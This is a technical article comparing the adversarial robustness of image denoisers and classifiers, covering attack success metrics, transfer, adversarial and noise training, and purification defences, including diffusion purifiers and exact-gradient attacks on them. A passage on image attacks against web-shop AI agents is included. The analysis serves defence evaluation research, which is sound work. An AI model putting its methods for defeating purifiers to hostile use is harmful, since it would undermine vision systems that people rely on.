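Most research on adversarial perturbations concerns image classifiers, networks that assign a label such as "panda" to a picture. Szegedy and colleagues described classifiers' vulnerability to these perturbations in 2014, and Genzel and colleagues report that more than 2,500 publications had dealt with it by 2020. Denoisers are also vulnerable, but what counts as a failure is different because they don't output labels.

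### What counts as a successful attack

A classifier computes a score for every possible label and outputs the label with the highest score. Its margin on a picture x is

m(x) = score of the correct label − highest score of any other label

An attack succeeds if it makes the margin negative. Pictures with a margin of zero form the decision boundary. A perturbation that stops just short of the boundary leaves the label unchanged, and a slightly larger one changes it. Researchers therefore report robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that the classifier still labels correctly under attack.

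A denoiser's error grows gradually, so calculating a success rate requires choosing a threshold. Ning and colleagues' results for individual pictures show how much the rate depends on that threshold. The table shows how many of the twelve pictures in Set12 the non-blind DnCNN restores to a given PSNR, with and without an attack that changes each pixel by up to 3 grey levels.

| Lowest acceptable PSNR | Pictures that pass with Gaussian noise | Pictures that pass under attack |
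|---|---|---|
| 28.5 dB | 12 | 12 |
| 29.0 dB | 12 | 9 |
| 29.5 dB | 9 | 4 |
| 30.0 dB | 8 | 2 |

The denoiser looks perfectly robust with a threshold of 28.5 dB, but if the threshold is raised to 30 dB, the same attack defeats it on six of the eight pictures that it restored well enough before the attack.

Denoisers and classifiers also differ in what counts as the correct answer, which is the clean image for a denoiser and the label a person would give for a classifier. Robust accuracy tests agreement with that label only on images close to ordinary photographs. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 pictures on which pairs of adversarially trained classifiers gave opposite answers, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each classifier matched people's choices only about half the time,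 but two classifiers that always disagree must average 50 per cent. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3 per cent of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3 per cent of the time. A classifier can therefore resist small perturbations and still have its category boundaries in the wrong places.

### Typical outcomes at similar budgets

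Tests of classifiers usually allow each pixel to change by up to 8 grey levels on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 pictures in ten classes, or by up to 4 on ImageNet. An ordinary classifier rarely stays accurate under such changes. In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) trained one that labelled 74.5 per cent of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, and an attack reduced this to 0.2 per cent.

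Adversarial training makes classifiers much more robust. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained classifiers, and the most robust one on CIFAR-10 kept 75.28 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The table compares such results with those of the two DnCNN versions under Ning and colleagues' direct attack. The ImageNet figures come from Reznik and colleagues and cover two of their classifiers.

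| Network | Change allowed per pixel (grey levels) | Without attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, CIFAR-10 | 8 | 74.5% | 0.2% |
| Most robust classifier, CIFAR-10 | 8 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-101, ImageNet | 4 | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| Adversarially trained Swin-L, ImageNet | 4 | 79.7% | 62.3% |
| Non-blind DnCNN, Set12 | 3 | 30.40 dB | 29.47 dB |
| Blind DnCNN-B, Set12 | 3 | 30.31 dB | 25.78 dB |

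No single number ranks the ordinary classifier's fall to 0.2 per cent accuracy against a loss of 0.9 or even 4.5 dB, although the classifier's result looks far worse. An accuracy of 0.2 per cent means that almost every picture has some perturbation within the budget that changes its label, but it doesn't measure whether the attack needed all 8 grey levels or only 1. A loss in decibels measures how much worse the output became on average, not whether anything important in the picture changed.

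Another difference is that the classifiers start from clean photographs, while the denoisers receive pictures that already contain random noise of strength 25, so the perturbation is a small part of what the denoisers have to remove.

### Does the lack of a decision boundary protect denoisers?

Genzel and colleagues give reasons to expect networks that output pictures to be more stable than classifiers. A classifier maps pictures to a few labels, so its output jumps at the decision boundary, and an attacker only has to push a picture across it. The output of a reconstruction network, which maps measurements to pictures, can vary continuously. Many reconstruction problems also have robust classical algorithms, which designers often use as templates for networks. They conclude that the weakness of classifiers does not automatically extend to reconstruction, but they do not claim that every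 reconstruction network is stable.

The argument explains why a classifier's failure is total, but not why it is so easy to cause. A classifier's scores are also continuous, and the jump comes only in the last step, which picks the highest score. If the scores changed slowly, the boundary would be far from most photographs, and a change of 8 grey levels would seldom reach it. The scores must therefore be very sensitive to the input, and a network that produces a picture can be equally sensitive.

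The number of pixels that affect each output may matter more. Suppose an output is a weighted sum of N pixel values, with weights of equal size. If each pixel value randomly rises or falls by the same amount, most of the changes cancel and the typical effect is proportional to √N. An attacker can choose which values rise and which fall so that all the changes add up, which makes the effect proportional to N, or √N times as large as that of the random perturbation.

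A classifier's score can depend on all 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour picture, for which √N is 388. A pixel in DnCNN's output depends on a window of 1,225 pixels, for which √N is 35. Real networks are nonlinear and have unequal weights, so these figures only illustrate the difference. They suggest that a denoiser's individual outputs should be less exposed to attack because each depends on fewer inputs, a reason unrelated to discrete labels.

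Denoisers also face choices between alternatives, such as whether a patch of sky contains an edge. The earlier example of a pixel that is either +50 or −50 shows how close this is to classification. At noise strength 25, the probability that the clean value is +50, given a noisy value y, is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.16y))

A classifier that distinguishes the two values would compute this same probability and output the more likely value. The ideal denoiser instead outputs their weighted average, 100p − 50.

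Rounding matters less as the noise gets weaker. At noise strength 25, y has to rise by about 37 grey levels to take p from 5 to 95 per cent. At strength 10, about 6 grey levels are enough, so the denoiser's output is close to a jump. Restorers designed to produce natural-looking pictures come even closer, because they avoid blends.

Genzel and colleagues' argument is therefore strongest for denoisers that minimise squared error under heavy noise. They are also right that a wrong choice in a denoiser spoils one feature of the image and leaves the rest intact. But if a doctor uses the denoised scan to decide whether cartilage is torn, that decision has its own boundary, and one false contour may be enough to change the result.

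### Damage to one part of a picture

An established explanation of attacks on classifiers is that tiny effects at many pixels add up. Ning and colleagues reasoned that if denoisers failed in the same way, a small piece of a perturbation should do nothing alone. But in their patch experiment, perturbing only 50 × 50 pixels, or keeping only a 30 × 30 piece of a perturbation made for the whole image, was enough to damage the output in that region. They contrast this with classification, where changing one region does not necessarily change the label.

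DnCNN's 35 × 35 window explains why the damage stays local, since a perturbation cannot affect anything more than 17 pixels beyond the patch. The experiment also shows that an isolated piece of the perturbation can still work, which the window does not guarantee, but the evidence is an example picture without average losses. Repeating the test on a transformer such as SwinIR, which can combine information from a larger area, would show whether the damage stays local without such a small window.

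Doubling the error inside a 30 × 30 patch of a 256 × 256 picture lowers the PSNR by less than 0.2 dB, so PSNR can miss local damage to a denoiser's output. A classifier's robust accuracy does reflect a successful local attack, because the attack changes the predicted label.

### How much the picture matters

Ning and colleagues describe the weakness of denoisers as independent of picture content. DnCNN's losses in decibels vary from picture to picture, but the damage in grey levels hardly varies. The attack adds a root-mean-square error of between 3.0 and 3.8 grey levels on each of the twelve pictures, assuming the added error is independent of the error already present.

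How well an attack on a classifier works depends strongly on the picture. Of every 100 ImageNet pictures, Swin-L mislabels about 20 without any attack. AutoAttack changes the label of about 17 more and fails on the remaining 62. The attack changes a picture's label only if the picture is close enough to a decision boundary.

### Is transfer really stronger between denoisers?

Ning and colleagues report that perturbations transfer much better between denoisers than between classifiers. Perturbations computed on DnCNN lowered the performance of several other denoisers by about 1 dB. For classifiers, they rely on earlier findings that PGD attacks transfer poorly, for example from ResNet to VGG models, which have a different architecture. They did not compare the two kinds of transfer side by side.

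Part of the contrast could come from how researchers count success. A perturbation made for one classifier counts as transferring to another only if it pushes the picture across the second network's decision boundary, so one that moves the picture most of the way counts as a complete failure. For a denoiser, the average includes every partial loss in quality.

Ning and colleagues' formal definition of transfer includes a threshold, a minimum rise in the error of both networks. DnCNN's perturbations would transfer to SwinIR on all twelve pictures with a threshold of 0.5 dB, but on only four with a threshold of 1 dB. A fairer comparison would measure how far a perturbation lowers the second classifier's margin, even when the label stays the same.

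The claim also does not cover all denoisers, since perturbations made for the blind DnCNN-B hardly affect non-blind networks.

### Gaussian noise in training

Training with extra Gaussian noise protected Krainovic and colleagues' denoisers as well as adversarial training did, but it protects classifiers much less. When Stalder and colleagues added noise to images during both training and use, their ordinary classifier's accuracy under attack rose from 0.2 to 25.5 per cent, while its accuracy without an attack fell from 74.5 to 68.5 per cent. An attack designed to cope with the randomness reduced the accuracy under attack to 12.0 per cent.

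A classifier that tolerates random noise can still be vulnerable to much smaller computed perturbations. Suppose noise of strength σ changes a picture's label only once in a hundred tries. If the decision boundary is roughly flat near the picture, its nearest point is about 2.3σ away. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, so the noise has a length of about 55σ. A computed perturbation about one twenty-fourth the size of the noise can therefore change the label.

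Denoisers show the same gap between random and computed perturbations as classifiers do, but they may benefit more from training with noise because of their loss. Squared error penalises even slight changes that noise causes in the output. A classifier's loss is close to zero once the network gives the right label a high probability, so adding noise does little to move the decision boundary further from the training example. None of these studies tested this explanation directly.

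### The price of adversarial training

Adversarial training makes classifiers less accurate on ordinary pictures. Bunzel found that the ten most robust models trail the best standard model by an average of 5.85 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 13.06 points on ImageNet. Part of this gap exists because the best standard models also have better designs. When all the robust models, including older and weaker ones, are compared with standard models of the same or a closely related design, they trail by an average of 7.59 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.52 points on ImageNet.

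Adversarial training raised the error rate on ImageNet from about 18 to 27 per cent, an increase of nearly half. Yan and colleagues' hybrid adversarial training raised the squared error of the denoiser DnCNN-B on ordinary noise by only about 8 per cent.

The denoiser also gained less from adversarial training, recovering at most 44 per cent of the performance it lost to the attack. The ImageNet classifiers in Bunzel's comparison average 46.69 per cent accuracy under attacks that would leave an ordinary classifier with almost none. Researchers have also put far more effort into classifiers. Stalder and colleagues report that one of the leading CIFAR-10 models trained on 500 million artificially generated images, while Yan and colleagues trained their denoiser against a one-step attack. More intensive training might protect denoisers better, but it might also have greater drawbacks.

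### Denoisers as protection for classifiers

Because denoisers remove noise, an obvious way to defend a classifier is to denoise each picture before classifying it. Researchers call this adversarial purification, and its main attraction is that the classifier does not need to be retrained.

An attacker who knows about the denoiser can attack both networks as one. If f is the denoiser and L the classifier's loss, the chain rule gives the gradient for the combination:

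gradient of L(f(x)) with respect to x = J(x)ᵀ × (gradient of L at f(x))

The gradient on the right shows how the image that reaches the classifier should change to raise the classifier's loss. The denoiser's Jacobian J(x) converts this into changes to the attacker's image. Patterns that the denoiser suppresses contribute almost nothing, so the attack concentrates on patterns that the denoiser lets through and the classifier is sensitive to.

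A denoiser that removes most of a perturbation may not stop it from changing the classifier's label. Suppose the denoiser removes nine tenths of a perturbation of 8 grey levels. A viewer could not see the remaining 0.8 grey levels, but they still change the label if the classifier's boundary is only 0.5 grey levels away in that direction. Stalder and colleagues make the same point geometrically, noting that a filter which pushes a picture back towards its original cannot help if the boundary almost touches the original.

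Their experiment supports this. They used a bilateral filter, a classical denoiser that averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar brightness, during both training and testing, and accuracy under attack rose only from 0.2 to 1.0 per cent. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) likewise finds that purification usually weakens or redirects a perturbation and seldom restores the classifier's original response.

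Testing against an attacker who does not know the defence can therefore make the defence look much stronger than it is. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) studied AI agents that read pages from web shops. Against an uninformed attacker, compressing the images as JPEGs kept accuracy at 40.0 per cent, and adding Gaussian noise kept it at 39.6 per cent. When the attacker took the defence into account, these figures fell to 8.3 and 12.1 per cent.

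### Diffusion purifiers under stronger attacks

The most successful purifiers use diffusion models, the denoisers used in many image generators. These purifiers add Gaussian noise to the picture to mask the perturbation, then remove the noise in many small steps.

Adding more noise hides more of the perturbation but also more of the picture. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with data that have two peaks, at +1 and −1. A sample from one peak can become so noisy that the denoising steps move it to the other, which changes its class. This is another instance of the two-value problem.

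These purifiers are hard to test because differentiating through their many steps takes a lot of memory and their random noise makes each gradient unreliable. A common shortcut computes the gradient as if the purifier returned its input unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities* explains that this works for blurring and JPEG compression, which alter pictures only slightly, but not for diffusion purifiers, which alter even clean pictures considerably. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) had already questioned whether the usual tests were strong enough.

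In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) solved the memory problem by storing only the intermediate pictures and recomputing each step as they worked backwards. This gives exact gradients, which they averaged over 20 random runs. The table shows how the reported accuracy of diffusion purification on CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8 grey levels, has fallen. The second and fourth figures come from earlier studies that Liu and Wei (2025) cite in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*.

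| How the attack handles the purifier | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Approximate gradients, in the original evaluation | 70.64% |
| Full gradients averaged over random runs, in a re-evaluation | 46.84% |
| Exact gradients, Du and colleagues | 42.75% |
| Randomness controlled, so that the purifier is deterministic | 16.8% |

Measured robustness depends heavily on the details of the attack. *DiffAttack* (2023) reported lowering robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 20 per cent compared with earlier attacks. But when Du and colleagues ran it on the same kind of purifier with their own checks, it left accuracy at 61.57 per cent, while their own attack lowered it to 42.75 per cent.

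Of the figures in the last two rows, 42.75 per cent is the better guide to what an attacker can achieve in practice, because a defender normally draws fresh random numbers for every picture. The other figure, 16.8 per cent, is closer to the protection that the purifier gives without randomness.

Liu and Wei also found that these purifiers do not bring an attacked picture closer to the original. On CIFAR-10, attacked pictures started about 5 grey levels away from the clean ones, and one widely used type of diffusion model left them about 17 away. This lowered the PSNR from roughly 34 to 24 dB. The model still protected many labels, so success at either denoising or protecting labels is poor evidence of success at the other.

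They attribute the protection partly to randomness, which makes the attacker's gradient misleading, and partly to compression. With the random numbers fixed, the purifier shrank the distances between neighbouring pictures to about a quarter of their original size. But it mostly preserved differences that resemble those between natural images. Attackers can still use these differences, just as they can use changes that look like part of the picture, which a denoiser has to keep.

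Newer purifiers do better, but the evidence for them is incomplete. Nguyen and colleagues' NADD uses more noise and steers the result towards a ring around the original picture, close enough to keep the content but too far away to restore the perturbation. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 71.09 per cent under AutoAttack and 59.52 per cent under PGD averaged over random runs. The lower figure is the better estimate because it comes from the more effective attack.

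On ImageNet, NADD kept 44.23 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 4 grey levels, which Nguyen and colleagues present as a record. The adversarially trained Swin-L keeps 62.3 per cent at the same limit, but it is a much larger classifier than the ones they compared. Nguyen and colleagues leave attacks tailored to NADD for future work, and *Keep It Real* (2025) warns that defences often look stronger than they are until someone tests them with such attacks.

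Cleaning the picture seems to help more when the classifier is already robust. Stalder and colleagues combined adversarial training with added noise and bilateral filtering. For one classifier, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 64.40 to 73.08 per cent, and it was still 70.9 per cent under the version of AutoAttack that accounts for randomness. Adversarial training moves the decision boundary further from the picture, so a weakened perturbation is less likely to push the picture across it.
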